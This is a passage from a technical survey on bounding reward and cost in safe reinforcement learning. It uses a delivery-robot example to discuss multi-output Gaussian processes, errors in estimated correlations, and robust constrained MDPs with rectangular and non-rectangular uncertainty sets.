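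More recent designs still assume that toxicity and efficacy are independent. In *Early Phase Dose‐Finding Designs for CAR‐T Cell Therapies*, Chen, Mozgunov and colleagues (2026) make this assumption for treatments that use a patient's modified immune cells, citing Cunanan and Koopmeiners as justification. When they simulated a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the share of trials in which each dose was chosen changed by less than 3 percentage points.

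The exception was missing data. When patients left the simulated trial after a serious side effect, the researchers could no longer measure whether the treatment was working for them, and the share of correct choices fell by 5 to 10 percentage points in the scenarios with unsafe doses. Chen and colleagues conclude that correcting this bias requires a joint model. The delivery robot would have the same problem if every serious collision ended the shift and the engineers left unfinished shifts out of the reward average. They would then estimate the reward only from shifts without a serious collision, so even a perfectly computed separate bound would be centred on the wrong number.

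## Predicting reward and cost with one multi-output model

Engineers often want to predict the returns of an untried policy from the results of similar ones. For the delivery robot, the policies might differ only in their speed limit. A Gaussian process (GP) can predict one return. A multi-output GP predicts both reward and cost and models the correlation between them, so a reward measurement can also change the predicted cost. This sometimes makes the cost bound much narrower, but the narrower bound is only as reliable as the estimated correlation, which is often wrong when the data set is small.

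### One kernel for two returns

A GP relies on a kernel, k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the returns of two policies, x and x′. It is high for similar speed limits and falls towards zero as they move apart. The standard multi-output GP, the intrinsic coregionalization model (ICM), multiplies one such kernel by a 2 × 2 table, B:

Cov(f_s(x), f_t(x′)) = B_st k(x, x′).

Here s and t each stand for reward or cost, which this literature calls tasks, and B is the task covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries set how much each return varies across policies. Its off-diagonal entry, B_RC, sets how much the two returns vary together, and dividing it by √(B_RR B_CC) gives the task correlation, ρ₀. If both variances are 1, ρ₀ is 0.8, and k is 0.9 for speed limits of 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second, the covariance between the reward at the first limit and the cost at the second is 0.8 × 0.9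 = 0.72.

The task correlation ρ₀ describes the true returns of different policies, while ρ describes the errors in the estimates for one policy. The two are equal before any data arrive, because the model then predicts the same average return for every policy and its errors are the policies' differences from that average. Once the engineers have taken measurements, ρ and ρ₀ can differ.

The ICM makes the strong assumptions that reward and cost vary equally smoothly with the speed limit and that ρ₀ is the same everywhere. In practice, collisions might jump at a certain speed while deliveries rise steadily. A more flexible version, the linear model of coregionalization, sums several products of this kind, each with its own kernel.

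### The kernel in the quadrotor experiments

Berkenkamp and colleagues, who tuned a quadrotor under safety constraints, build their joint model differently. They treat the choice of function as one more input. Setting this input to 0 gives the performance of a controller setting, and setting it to 1 gives the first safety function, which must stay above zero. The two functions become a single function with a longer list of inputs, so existing proofs for one function still apply. Their example kernel has three parts:

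- k_f + k_fg for two performance values
- k_g + k_fg for two safety values
- k_fg for one value of each.

In effect, performance and safety each have a private component and share a third one. If the three kernels are multiples of each other, the model is an ICM. But k_fg is a covariance function, so performance and safety cannot have a negative covariance at the same setting. This constraint would be wrong for a robot that delivers more parcels but has more collisions at higher speeds, because its safety margin shrinks as its performance improves. The engineers could fix this by modelling the cost instead of the safety margin.

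The experiments don't seem to have used the shared component. Berkenkamp and colleagues report a Matérn kernel, a common choice for functions that are not perfectly smooth, and give settings for each function, but they don't mention k_fg. In the test with a limit on rotation speed, for example, the length-scale (the distance over which values stay similar) was 0.05 for performance and 0.2 for the rotation constraint. In the simpler test with a linear controller, the safety constraint was the performance function itself, so there was no second function to correlate. The quadrotor's safe flights are therefore not evidence that a joint model of reward and cost works.

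They did share information between flying speeds, by multiplying the kernel over controller settings by a kernel over speeds. This has the same form as an ICM, with speeds as the tasks. Data from flights at 1 metre per second helped them find safe settings at speeds up to 1.8 metres per second. They fixed the similarity between speeds in advance, as they did every other kernel setting. They warn that if a method fits these settings to data it also chooses, its intervals may not contain the true function. The same warning would apply to a fitted ρ₀.

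### When the joint model changes neither bound

Suppose the engineers have measured both returns, without noise, for the same list of policies. Let K be the table of kernel values between these policies, and let k* list the kernel values between them and a new policy, x*. The covariance of all the measurements is B ⊗ K, which means that each entry of B multiplies a full copy of K. To predict the new policy's returns, the model multiplies the measurements by

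(B ⊗ k*ᵀ)(B ⊗ K)⁻¹ = BB⁻¹ ⊗ k*ᵀK⁻¹ = I ⊗ k*ᵀK⁻¹.

B has cancelled. The predicted cost is k*ᵀK⁻¹y_C, where y_C lists the measured costs, and the measured rewards have no effect on it. The covariance of the remaining errors is

B × (k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*),

so the variance for cost is also the same as in a separate GP with the same kernel. Bonilla, Chai and Williams (2007), in *Multi-task Gaussian Process Prediction*, describe this as a cancellation of transfer between tasks. The rewards could have helped only by hinting at the costs of the tested policies, and the engineers already know those costs exactly.

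The economist Arnold Zellner published a similar result for linear regressions in 1962. If the errors of several regressions are correlated, fitting them together is usually more precise than fitting them separately. But when every regression has the same explanatory variables, the joint fit gives the same coefficients as the separate ones, because a product like the one above cancels. In Zellner's problem, the correlation is in the noise. For a GP, however, noise generally prevents the cancellation, though not when its covariance is a multiple of B.

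Mining engineers and geologists call these models kriging when they predict one quantity across a map from its own measurements, and cokriging when they also use measurements of a second quantity. *Optimal designs for some bivariate cokriging models* (2020) proves that the second quantity's measurements cancel out under a weaker condition. If both quantities are measured at the same places, the kernel of the predicted quantity only has to be proportional to the covariance between the two, and the other quantity can have any kernel. For the robot, this means that if the cost measurements are exact, the reward measurements add nothing to the cost prediction, whether or not they are noisy.

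If the engineers also fit the length-scale, the joint model may end up with a different one from the separate models, and the predictions will then differ. Joint fitting is also slower because a GP's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. One model with both returns takes about four times as long as two models with one each. The joint model still supplies a correlation, ρ, which equals ρ₀ at every new policy because B multiplies a single number in the formula for the remaining errors. The joint model can therefore improve the bound on a combined score, which depends on ρ, even when it leaves both separate bounds unchanged.

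### Using reward data where cost data are scarce

Counting parcels is easy, but a technician may have to watch hours of video to count near misses. Suppose the engineers expect a new policy to have a reward return of 10 and a cost return of 4, each with a variance of 1. They measure its reward with a noise variance of 0.1 and don't measure its cost. A separate GP learns nothing about the cost, whose standard deviation stays at 1. If ρ₀ is 0.8, the joint model reduces the variance to

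1 − 0.8² / (1 + 0.1) = 0.418,

so the standard deviation falls to 0.65. The table compares this with two cases in which the engineers also measure the cost.

| Measurements of the new policy | Standard deviation of cost, separate model | Joint model with ρ₀ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and cost, noise variance 0.1 each | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Reward with noise variance 0.1, cost with noise variance 1 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
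| Reward only, noise variance 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The improvement grows from 6% to 35% as the cost data get worse. In the last row, the error correlation ρ has also fallen from 0.8 to 0.37, because the engineers have already learned most of what they can from the reward.

The cokriging literature describes the same pattern. *When Doesn't Cokriging Outperform Kriging?* (2015) gives an example in which the second quantity has been measured at more places than the first. As the data become dense, the joint model's mean squared error approaches 1 − ρ₀²/2 times that of the separate model. In this limit, the joint model's typical error is only about 6% smaller at ρ₀ = 0.5 and about 1% smaller at ρ₀ = 0.2.

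*Fixed Rank co-Kriging* (2026) tested a more lopsided case on simulated maps, with one quantity measured at 5% of the sites and the other at 80%. The joint model predicted the scarce quantity better than a separate model did, and its advantage grew with the correlation between the two quantities. It also did better when the scarce quantity had no measurements in one part of the map. A robot's engineers would face a similar situation if they had reward data for every corridor but no cost data for the east one. However, the simulation used the same correlation across the whole map. The engineers would have to assume that the correlation between reward and cost also held in the east corridor, and they couldn't check this without cost data from there.

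### The price of a false correlation

With ρ₀ = 0.8, the joint model's 95% upper bound on cost is

4 + 0.727 × (measured reward − 10) + 1.6449 × 0.647.

If the measured reward is 10, the joint bound is 5.06, well below the separate bound of 5.64. But if reward and cost are unrelated, the joint bound is wrong because it uses too small a standard deviation and shifts with the reward. The true standard deviation of the cost around the joint prediction is then 1.26, not 0.65, so the nominal 95% bound holds only about 80% of the time.

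This average hides large differences between policies.

| Measured reward | Separate upper bound on cost | Joint upper bound | How often the joint bound holds if ρ₀ is really 0 | How often the separate bound holds if ρ₀ is really 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.64 | 3.61 | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.64 | 5.06 | 86% | 99.5% |
| 12 | 5.64 | 6.52 | 99% | 62% |
| Average over all policies | | | 80% | 95% |

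A false positive correlation makes slow policies look safe, because the model predicts few collisions when the reward is low. It also makes the engineers needlessly reject the policy with a reward of 12, since its bound of 6.52 is above the cost limit of 6. A false negative correlation would be more dangerous, because with ρ₀ = −0.8 the policy with a reward of 12 would get the bound of 3.61, and engineers looking for high rewards would want to deploy it.

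The last column shows that ignoring a real correlation also causes errors. The separate bound holds 95% of the time on average, but it is too low for the most productive policies, which are the ones the engineers want to choose. So separate models are not necessarily the cautious option when nobody has measured the cost.

### Why small data sets give the wrong correlation

Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, tested how well the ICM recovers a known task correlation. They wanted to reuse old experiments (the sources) to speed up a new one (the target), but the model is the same as for reward and cost. In their first, easy case, each source was the target multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, so the true correlation was exactly 1. With five measurements of the target and four of a source, the standard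 model estimated a correlation of 0.88.

They trace such errors to two problems. The first comes from standardising the tasks. Because the tasks have different units and averages, engineers usually subtract each task's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They have to estimate both from the same few measurements, and errors in those estimates carry over into the correlation. Hvarfner and colleagues derive a formula for the relative error in the correlation, which has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2N) for N source measurements, or about 20% for 12 measurements.

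The second problem remains even if the standardisation is perfect. With N policies for which both returns are known, the variance of the estimated correlation is at least

(1 − ρ₀²)² / (N(1 + ρ₀²)).

For eight policies and ρ₀ = 0.5, this means a standard error of at least 0.24. (Each of the N pairs comes from a different policy. Repeated episodes of one policy would measure ρ instead.) The error can be even larger with a GP, because neighbouring policies have nearly the same returns and hardly count as separate pairs. Hvarfner and colleagues show that the effective number of pairs is at most (D/ℓ)^d, where D is the width of the range of policies, ℓ is the length-scale and d is the number of settings that vary. If the robot's speed limit ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second and the length-scale is 0.5, the engineers have at most four effective pairs, however many policies they test. The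 standard error at ρ₀ = 0.5 is then at least 0.34.

In one simulation, two sources each had a true correlation of 0.8 with the target. One run, with five measurements of the target and four of each source, estimated these correlations as +1.00 and −0.95. If the delivery engineers used these estimates when ρ₀ was 0.8, their 95% cost bounds would hold about 77% and 65% of the time, respectively.

Hvarfner and colleagues recommend three remedies:

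1. Fit each task's mean and scale together with the rest of the model, so that the model can weigh them against the other evidence.
2. Allow only correlations of zero or more.
3. Measure some of the target at the same inputs as the sources.

The first remedy suits reward and cost well. The second is harder to justify because the robot's engineers don't choose how reward and cost are related, and the correlation could have either sign. Hvarfner and colleagues defend it by arguing that nobody would deliberately choose a source that is negatively correlated with the target. The engineers could restrict the sign only if they knew what caused the correlation, for example that the policies differ only in speed.

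The first two remedies helped, but not on every problem. The textbook ICM did worse than a single-task GP, which ignored the sources, on the easiest test functions, where reusing old data should have helped most. With the first remedy, the ICM matched the single-task GP on these functions but still did worse on harder ones. It did better than the single-task GP at tuning simulated neural networks, where the sources were again shifted and rescaled copies of the target. On tuning tasks where the relationship between the sources and the target was less exact, no version was always best.

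### Shared inputs and the trade-off they create

To test the third remedy, Hvarfner and colleagues again set the true correlation between the target and each of two sources to 0.8. They made eight measurements of the target and eight of each source, and varied how many of the target's measurements used the same inputs as a source. The table shows the results for two standard test functions, five-dimensional Ackley and six-dimensional Hartmann. A run counts as a sign error if at least one of its estimated correlations has the wrong sign.

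| Function | Shared inputs | Mean estimated correlation | Runs with a sign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 0 | 0.11 | 70% |
| Ackley | 4 | 0.47 | 40% |
| Ackley | 8 | 0.62 | 10% |
| Hartmann | 0 | 0.15 | 70% |
| Hartmann | 4 | 0.43 | 40% |
| Hartmann | 8 | 0.49 | 30% |

Each row summarises only ten runs, so the percentages are rough, but both functions show the same clear trend. The model learned almost nothing about the correlation without shared inputs, and still underestimated it on average with eight.

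Better estimates of the correlation did not consistently improve optimisation. Hvarfner and colleagues explain that shared inputs leave less of the range explored. The cancellation result suggests another reason. Measuring both tasks at the same inputs with little noise is the best way to learn ρ₀, but ρ₀ then hardly affects the individual predictions. Engineers who measure reward and cost for every policy can therefore learn the correlation but have little use for it in their separate bounds. If they instead measure reward and cost for different policies, they could benefit a great deal from the correlation but can't estimate it reliably. Wachi and colleagues measured both returns at the same targets, so they probably lost little in their separate bounds by fitting independent GPs.

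A compromise is to measure reward for every policy and cost for only some of them, spread over the whole range of speed limits. The policies with both measurements provide evidence about ρ₀, which can improve the cost predictions for the rest. Eight such pairs of measurements would be enough only if the correlation is strong. The standard error of the estimate is at least 0.10 at ρ₀ = 0.8, but at least 0.31 at ρ₀ = 0.3, so the engineers could not tell the weaker correlation from zero. If they want a bound on a combined score, they can avoid this compromise, because measuring reward and cost on the same policies helps them learn ρ₀, and the bound depends on ρ₀ at every speed limit.

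### Widening the bounds for an uncertain correlation

Instead of trusting one estimate of the correlation, engineers can make the bounds wide enough for every plausible value. Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, do this for a machine that engineers tune with the help of cheap simulations. The machine and its simulations are the tasks. The method starts with a prior distribution over the task correlation matrix, Σ, updates it with the data, and draws samples from the result. It then works as follows:

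1. Choose a reference matrix, Σ′, and a set of plausible matrices that together have a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ.
2. Find a factor γ large enough that, for every matrix in the set, the model's standard deviation is at most γ times the one under Σ′.
3. Use the standard deviation under Σ′ with the multiplier

γ × max β(Σ)^½ + λ × 2‖y‖/σ_n.

Here β(Σ)^½ is the multiplier that would be enough if Σ were known, and the maximum is over the plausible set. The second term accounts for the effect of Σ on the predicted means, where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements, σ_n is the noise standard deviation, and λ is another factor that depends on the plausible set. If the original multiplier fails with probability at most ε, the theorem guarantees that the widened bounds hold for all inputs and tasks at once with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε). The guaranteed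 probability is about 95% when δ and ε are both 2.5%.

With two tasks, if Σ′ has correlation a, then γ² must be at least (1 + b)/(1 + a) and (1 − b)/(1 − a) for every plausible correlation b. For the policy whose cost nobody has measured, suppose the engineers are confident that ρ₀ lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The best choice of a is then about 0.65, which gives a γ of 1.07 and a widened standard deviation of 0.84, still better than the separate model's 1. If the range is 0.3 to 0.9, the widened standard deviation is 1.02, and the joint model loses its advantage.

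These figures leave out the second term, which can be large. One reward measurement one unit away from its expected value, with a noise variance of 0.1, would add at least 6.3 standard deviations to the multiplier. Lübsen and colleagues also leave this term out of their simulations, to avoid "overly conservative error bounds". They argue that the theorem covers every task, while only the real machine has to be safe. They also fix β at 4, which makes the basic multiplier 2. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to the version they tested.

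Such shortcuts are common. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) examine SafeOpt, the family of methods that includes the quadrotor method. As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the proven multiplier with an unproven one, usually 2, and so lost its safety guarantee. In their numerical experiments, such multipliers produced bounds that the true function clearly violated. A better formula gives a proven multiplier that is only slightly larger, but it requires a limit on the function's complexity that engineers currently have no reliable way to determine. Separate GPs have this problem too, and a correct ρ₀ would not solve it.

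Lübsen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system that synchronises lasers at the European XFEL, a large X-ray laser in Germany. For each measurement of the main task, the method made 15 measurements of two supplementary tasks, which stood in for imperfect simulations. It found the best controller settings at every level of inaccuracy they tried, but needed more measurements when the simulations were less accurate. With five lasers and model errors of up to 10%, it found better settings than two other safe methods and needed fewer measurements of the main task. Each step took about twice as long to compute as in an ordinary multi-task method. These results measure speed and quality, not how often the widened bounds held.

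### Choosing which return to measure

If one return can help predict the other, engineers may save money by measuring only one of them for some policies. *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer, 2022) presents an algorithm that chooses both the next input and the output to measure there. It picks the pair about which the model is most uncertain, considering only inputs that are safe with high probability. The table shows how many measurements the algorithm needed, including the initial data, to reach a given prediction error.

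| Data | Joint model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two outputs | 24 | 38 |
| Simulation with four outputs | 83 | 115 |
| Petrol engine emissions, two outputs | 54 | 63 |

The joint model learned faster in all three cases, but it did not make the search safer. Between 96% and 99% of the chosen inputs were safe with either approach. This is unsurprising, because Li and colleagues use a separate GP to predict the safety value, such as the engine's temperature. The experiments show that correlated outputs can help predict each other, but they do not test whether reward data can support a bound on harm.

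*Coupling and selecting constraints in Bayesian optimization under uncertainties* (Pelamatti, Le Riche and colleagues, 2022) models several constraints jointly but keeps the objective separate. At each step, its algorithm measures the constraint that would reveal most about where the best safe design lies, so it can avoid running a computationally demanding simulation for a constraint that the design clearly meets or breaks. For a robot with a cost limit in each zone of a building, this would mean reviewing video only from zones where it is unclear whether the robot meets the limit. Costs in neighbouring zones are also more likely than reward and cost to have a stable correlation.

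Renganathan and Bachman put all objectives and constraints into one ICM. For each candidate design, the method computes how strongly the model's predictions depend on each other. For two outputs, this dependence is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between their predictions. If the dependence is above a threshold, the method measures only the outputs most informative about the rest. On a test problem with two objectives and six constraints, it made 692 measurements instead of the 1,280 needed to measure all eight outputs for each of the 160 designs. It also found better sets of designs than the competing methods on all four engineering problems in the study.

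The rule is less useful for a single reward and cost. At the recommended threshold of 0.0001, it would skip one of the two measurements whenever |ρ| exceeded about 0.014, which is far smaller than any correlation the engineers could reliably detect. It also provides no basis for choosing which one to skip, because reward is exactly as informative about cost as cost is about reward. With noise included, the rule favours the more precise measurement, which for the robot is the reward. Renganathan and Bachman leave the effect of wrong correlations to future work. Their method also uses a random draw of the model to check whether a design meets the constraints, so it may try designs that break them, which is acceptable in a simulation but not in a corridor full of people.

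The engineers should also consider what happens if ρ₀, the assumed correlation between reward and cost, is wrong. At ρ₀ = 0.8, measuring the reward with a noise variance of 0.1 cuts the standard deviation of the cost to 0.65, while measuring the cost with a noise variance of 1 cuts it to 0.71. With these noise levels, measuring the reward appears better whenever ρ₀ is above about 0.74. But if reward and cost turn out to be unrelated, the bound based on the reward measurement holds only 80% of the time on average, while a separate bound based on the cost measurement still holds 95% of the time.

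## Bounding reward and cost when both depend on uncertain dynamics

So far, two standard errors and ρ have described the engineers' uncertainty. If most of it comes from the transition model, the engineers can instead keep every model that the data have not ruled out and compute a policy's reward and cost returns in each. Each model gives a pair of returns, so the engineers don't have to estimate ρ, but they need a rule for turning many pairs into one decision. Some rules separate the two returns in each pair and make good policies look bad, while others keep the pairs together and accept unsafe policies.

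### A set of plausible models

Let 𝒫 be the set of plausible transition models, and write R(π, P) and C(π, P) for the returns of policy π in model P. The robust constrained problem is to

maximise min R(π, P) subject to max C(π, P) ≤ d,

where the minimum and the maximum each run over all models P in 𝒫. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem with harm written as a utility that must stay above a threshold. A policy that satisfies the condition meets the limit in every plausible model. It therefore also meets the limit in the real building, if the set contains the true model.

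If a set of dynamics models contains the true model 95% of the time, the lowest reward and the highest cost over the set are bounds that hold simultaneously at least 95% of the time. They need no Bonferroni correction, because either bound can fail only if the true model lies outside the set. The same argument covers any number of policies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, includes the version for a single return as an exercise.

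The price of this guarantee is width. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, builds the set with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. For each state and action, the set allows any transition probabilities whose absolute differences from the estimated ones add up to at most

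√((2/n) ln(2^S × S × A / δ)),

where n is the number of recorded transitions, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed failure probability.

In the two-state building described earlier, with 100 transitions from each state, one action and δ = 5%, the formula allows each transition probability to be wrong by up to 0.16. In the worst plausible model, the policy has a reward return of 8.07 and a cost return of 6.32, which exceeds the limit of 6. The standard error of 0.38 from the same data would give a 95% upper bound on cost of only 4.62.

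Crowds lower the reward and raise the cost in that building, so the same model is worst for both. In the version where crowds bring extra parcels, the worst models differ. The reward is lowest, at 8.75, if the corridors never become crowded, and the cost is highest, at 6.32, if they are crowded as often as the data allow. Subtracting this cost from this reward gives a score of 2.43, although the policy scores at least 5.61 in every model. Separate worst cases therefore give the correct worst combined score when ρ is −1, but they can badly understate it when ρ is positive.

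### Two policies in two models

A smaller example shows how the choice of rule changes the decision. Suppose the data leave only two plausible models of the building.

| Policy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Reward 10, cost 6 | Reward 4, cost 1 |
| Cautious | Reward 2, cost 1 | Reward 2, cost 1 |

If the engineers care about reward minus cost, the bold policy scores 4 in model A and 3 in model B, while the cautious policy scores 1 in both. The bold policy is therefore better whichever model is true. But a rule that takes the worst model for reward and cost separately combines the bold policy's reward of 4 in B with its cost of 6 in A, a pair that occurs in neither model. This gives the bold policy a score of −2, so the rule selects the cautious policy.

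A rule that rates each policy by its lowest score in any one model gives the bold policy 3 and selects it. Grand-Clément proves that such a rule never selects a policy that another policy beats in every model. If one policy scores higher than another in every model, its lowest score is higher too.

Now suppose the engineers have a firm cost limit of 5. They should reject the bold policy as long as model A remains plausible, because its cost there would be 6. Using separate worst models for reward and cost leads them to reject it. The limit concerns only cost, so the policy's reward in model A doesn't matter. If they instead checked the cost in model B, where the reward is lowest, they would find a cost of 1 and wrongly accept the policy.

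| Model used to judge the bold policy | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost | Passes the limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst model for each return | 4 | 6 | −2 | No |
| Model with the lowest reward (B) | 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes, wrongly |
| Model with the highest cost (A) | 10 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Model with the lowest reward minus cost (B) | 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes, wrongly |
| One random draw | 10 or 4 | 6 or 1 | 4 or 3 | Only if the draw is B |

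As before, a firm limit needs its own test, which here applies to the highest cost across the models. If the engineers also want to rank the policies that pass by a combined score, they should compute that score separately for each model.

### Training against the worst models

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) use the rule that gives the bold policy −2. They trained simulated robots with three altered versions of each simulator, for example by changing a walking robot's torso length. At every step, their method simulates the next state in each version, takes the lowest predicted future reward and the highest predicted future cost, and subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. They tested the agents on alterations that were not used in training.

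The table shows the averages over six tasks for one of the two learning algorithms they used.

| Worst case applied to | Reward | Average excess over the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither return | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both, separately | 752 | 0.10 |

Separate pessimism about the reward and cost returns gave the highest reward and the smallest excess over the cost limit. That excess, 0.10, is still large, because the limits were only 0.1 to 0.115 in the four tasks the paper describes in detail. But in a task with altered thigh lengths, the cost ended far below the limit, and Mankowitz and colleagues suggest their robust agents may be too conservative. They did not test a rule that takes reward and cost from the same model, so their results don't show whether it would have done better.

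Bossens starts from a different formulation, which finds the model with the lowest reward and checks the cost limit in that model. This is the rule that wrongly accepts the bold policy. Bossens notes that the formulation can use the model with the highest cost instead. That would reject the bold policy, but it would also assign it a reward of 10 when its reward might be only 4.

To fix this, Bossens looks for the single model that minimises reward minus λ times cost. One version trains an adversary that starts from the estimated transition model and gradually changes it to make the agent's task harder. In tests on inventory management and navigation with altered dynamics, the version with both changes performed best overall.

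This fix suits a combined score but can still miss a violation of a firm limit. For any λ below 1.2, the bold policy scores lower in model B than in model A, so the method checks the policy's cost in B, which is 1. Because this is below the limit, the method reduces λ further, making it even less likely to check model A.

### Drawing models at random

Posterior sampling draws one model at random at the start of each episode instead of searching for a worst model. The chance of drawing a model is its probability given the data. The agent uses the policy that would be best if the drawn model were true, then updates the probabilities with the new data. Reward and cost always come from the same draw, so the method never produces an impossible pair like 4 and 6.

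If the score is reward minus cost, this rule selects the bold policy whichever model it draws. With a limit of 5, it selects the bold policy whenever it draws B. If model A has a 30% probability, the chance that A is true but the agent draws B, and so exceeds the limit, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. Later draws will correct the mistake as data accumulate, but the collisions will already have happened. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore combine posterior sampling with pessimism about cost to limit the total violation.

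As and colleagues draw several models instead of one. Their method, LAMBDA, aims to

maximise max R(π, P) subject to max C(π, P′) ≤ d,

where P and P′ can be different models. The method works as follows:

1. Fit the world model to recorded sequences of images, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Draw five models from an approximate posterior and simulate the policy for 15 steps in each, using reward and cost critics to estimate what would happen afterwards.
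3. Keep the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates.
4. Adjust the policy to increase the reward estimate minus a penalty for cost. Increase the weight of the penalty if the cost estimate is above the limit, and reduce it otherwise.
5. After 100 rounds of these steps, run the policy for an episode, add the new data and start again.

If LAMBDA drew both models in the two-model example, it would give the bold policy a reward of 10 and a cost of 6, and reject it. Both figures happen to come from model A.

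The highest of five draws is also a weak upper bound. If the true model were like one more draw from the posterior, the highest of the five would bound the true value only 5/6 of the time, or 83%, by the ranking argument used in conformal prediction. A 95% bound would need 19 draws. LAMBDA also simulates only one sequence per draw, so the highest estimate partly reflects chance within that sequence.

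In experiments by As and colleagues on six simulated robot tasks, LAMBDA was the only method compared that met the cost limit of 25 in every task, with final costs from 9.1 to 23.1. It failed to learn one task, in which the robot had to push a box that hid the goal from view, but succeeded when the researchers made the box partly transparent.

They also tested a version of LAMBDA that averaged the five models' estimates instead of taking the highest. It generally earned less reward, was less safe and failed one task completely. This is evidence for combining optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, but the test changed both at once, so it does not show how much each contributes. It also did not include a version that kept each model's reward together with its cost, so it does not show whether a joint bound would improve LAMBDA.

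### Errors that several states share

The method of Mankowitz and colleagues splits up the models in a second way, by picking the worst next state afresh at every step. It does this even when the uncertain quantity, such as a robot's torso length, can't change between steps. This treats the set of models as rectangular, which means that any plausible transitions out of one state can occur together with any plausible transitions out of another. The name comes from geometry, because a point in a rectangle can combine any permitted horizontal coordinate with any permitted vertical one.

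Rectangularity makes the worst case easy to compute. If 𝒫_s is the set of plausible transition probabilities p out of state s, the lowest reward value satisfies

V_r(s) = r(s) + γ min Σ p(s′) V_r(s′),

where the minimum runs over all p in 𝒫_s. The highest cost value satisfies the same equation with c in place of r and a maximum in place of the minimum. Engineers can solve each equation by starting from a guess and updating one state at a time until the values stop changing.

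However, a rectangular set can include buildings that could not exist. Suppose the staff all eat lunch at one end of the building, but the engineers don't know which. The corridor at that end has a cost of 3 and the other has a cost of 1, so the total is 4 either way. But a rectangular set includes a building in which both corridors are crowded and the total is 6. If the cost limit is 5, the engineers would reject a safe robot.

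Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give two common reasons why uncertainty is not rectangular. One is a shared cause, like the lunch crowd. The other is the use of a joint confidence region for all the transition probabilities. Such a region limits their combined error, so a large error in one state reduces the error allowed in the others, even if the errors in different states are independent.

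The effect on the cost bound can be large. Suppose the robot's cost estimate is 4, with a standard error of 1 that comes from ten independent normal errors, one from each of ten states. The table compares three 95% upper bounds.

| Method | Upper bound on cost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bound on the total cost | 5.64 |
| Joint ellipsoid for the ten errors | 8.28 |
| Ten separate bounds with a Bonferroni correction | 12.15 |

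The last bound assumes that all ten errors take their worst values at once, which almost never happens. The ellipsoid allows for one large error or several moderate ones, but not ten large ones. It still gives a much wider bound than the ordinary method because it covers every weighted sum of the errors, as Scheffé's multiplier does.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, make a similar point about volume. A circle fills 79% of the smallest square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of the smallest box around it. A joint region would therefore exclude most of the combinations in the box.

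Coupling the states in this way narrows the reward and cost bounds, but the two bounds can still come from different models. Engineers who pick the worst model in a coupled set separately for each return can still get a score like −2 for the bold policy.

### Why coupled sets are hard to compute

Without rectangularity, engineers cannot find the worst model one state at a time. Grand-Clément shows that even for a fixed policy, deciding whether the lowest return over a general set of models is below a given value is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the problem grows.

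The proof can be illustrated with a robot that earns a reward only in its starting room. The set of possible models restricts which rooms connect and requires the total probability of entering each room to be 1. The worst model keeps the robot away from the starting room for as long as possible. The return reaches its theoretical minimum only if the robot can visit every room exactly once before coming back to the start. Finding the lowest return would therefore determine whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem.

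This result covers general sets, and some coupled sets may be easier. Kumar and colleagues study sets that put a single limit on the combined size of all the transition errors. They note that an earlier hardness proof relied on sets with many separate linear limits, so it does not apply to theirs. They show that each such set is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, each dividing the total error between the states differently. The worst case therefore combines the worst division of the error with the worst model for that division. This led to the first algorithms for evaluating a policy over such sets, which clearly outperformed brute-force search. Wang and Si report that the same group later evaluated policies in polynomial time for one type of limit, based on the sum of the absolute errors.

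Another approach builds all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors, such as how busy each part of the building is. Grand-Clément finds that computing the bound is also NP-hard in general under this approach, even with one factor. It becomes easy if the reward at each step doesn't depend on the next state, but the worst-case equations are then the same as those for the rectangular version of the uncertainty set. The engineers could compute the bound in that case, but modelling the shared factors would not have made it any less conservative.

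The best policy for a general set may also need memory. In an example from the lecture notes, one of two actions leads to a good state, but the agent doesn't know which. In the worst case, a policy without memory can do no better than choosing at random every time, which earns half the possible reward. A policy with memory chooses at random once and uses the result to choose correctly from then on.

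Wang and Si extend this idea to agents that run indefinitely. They prove that a learning policy has the best possible worst-case average reward if its average shortfall from the optimum shrinks to zero in every plausible model. The result doesn't require rectangularity. But such a policy can do arbitrarily badly at first, because early mistakes don't affect a long-run average. They therefore propose a policy that acts as if the worst model were true, keeps testing that assumption, and switches to learning if the data contradict it. Their theory covers a single reward with no cost limit. For the delivery robot, early mistakes might be collisions, which a good long-run average would not undo.

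### When a penalty cannot replace the limit

Many training methods, including LAMBDA, enforce the cost limit through a penalty. They maximise R − λ(C − d) and adjust λ until the policy meets the limit. With a single known model and the right λ, the penalised problem usually has the same best value as the original one, a property called strong duality.

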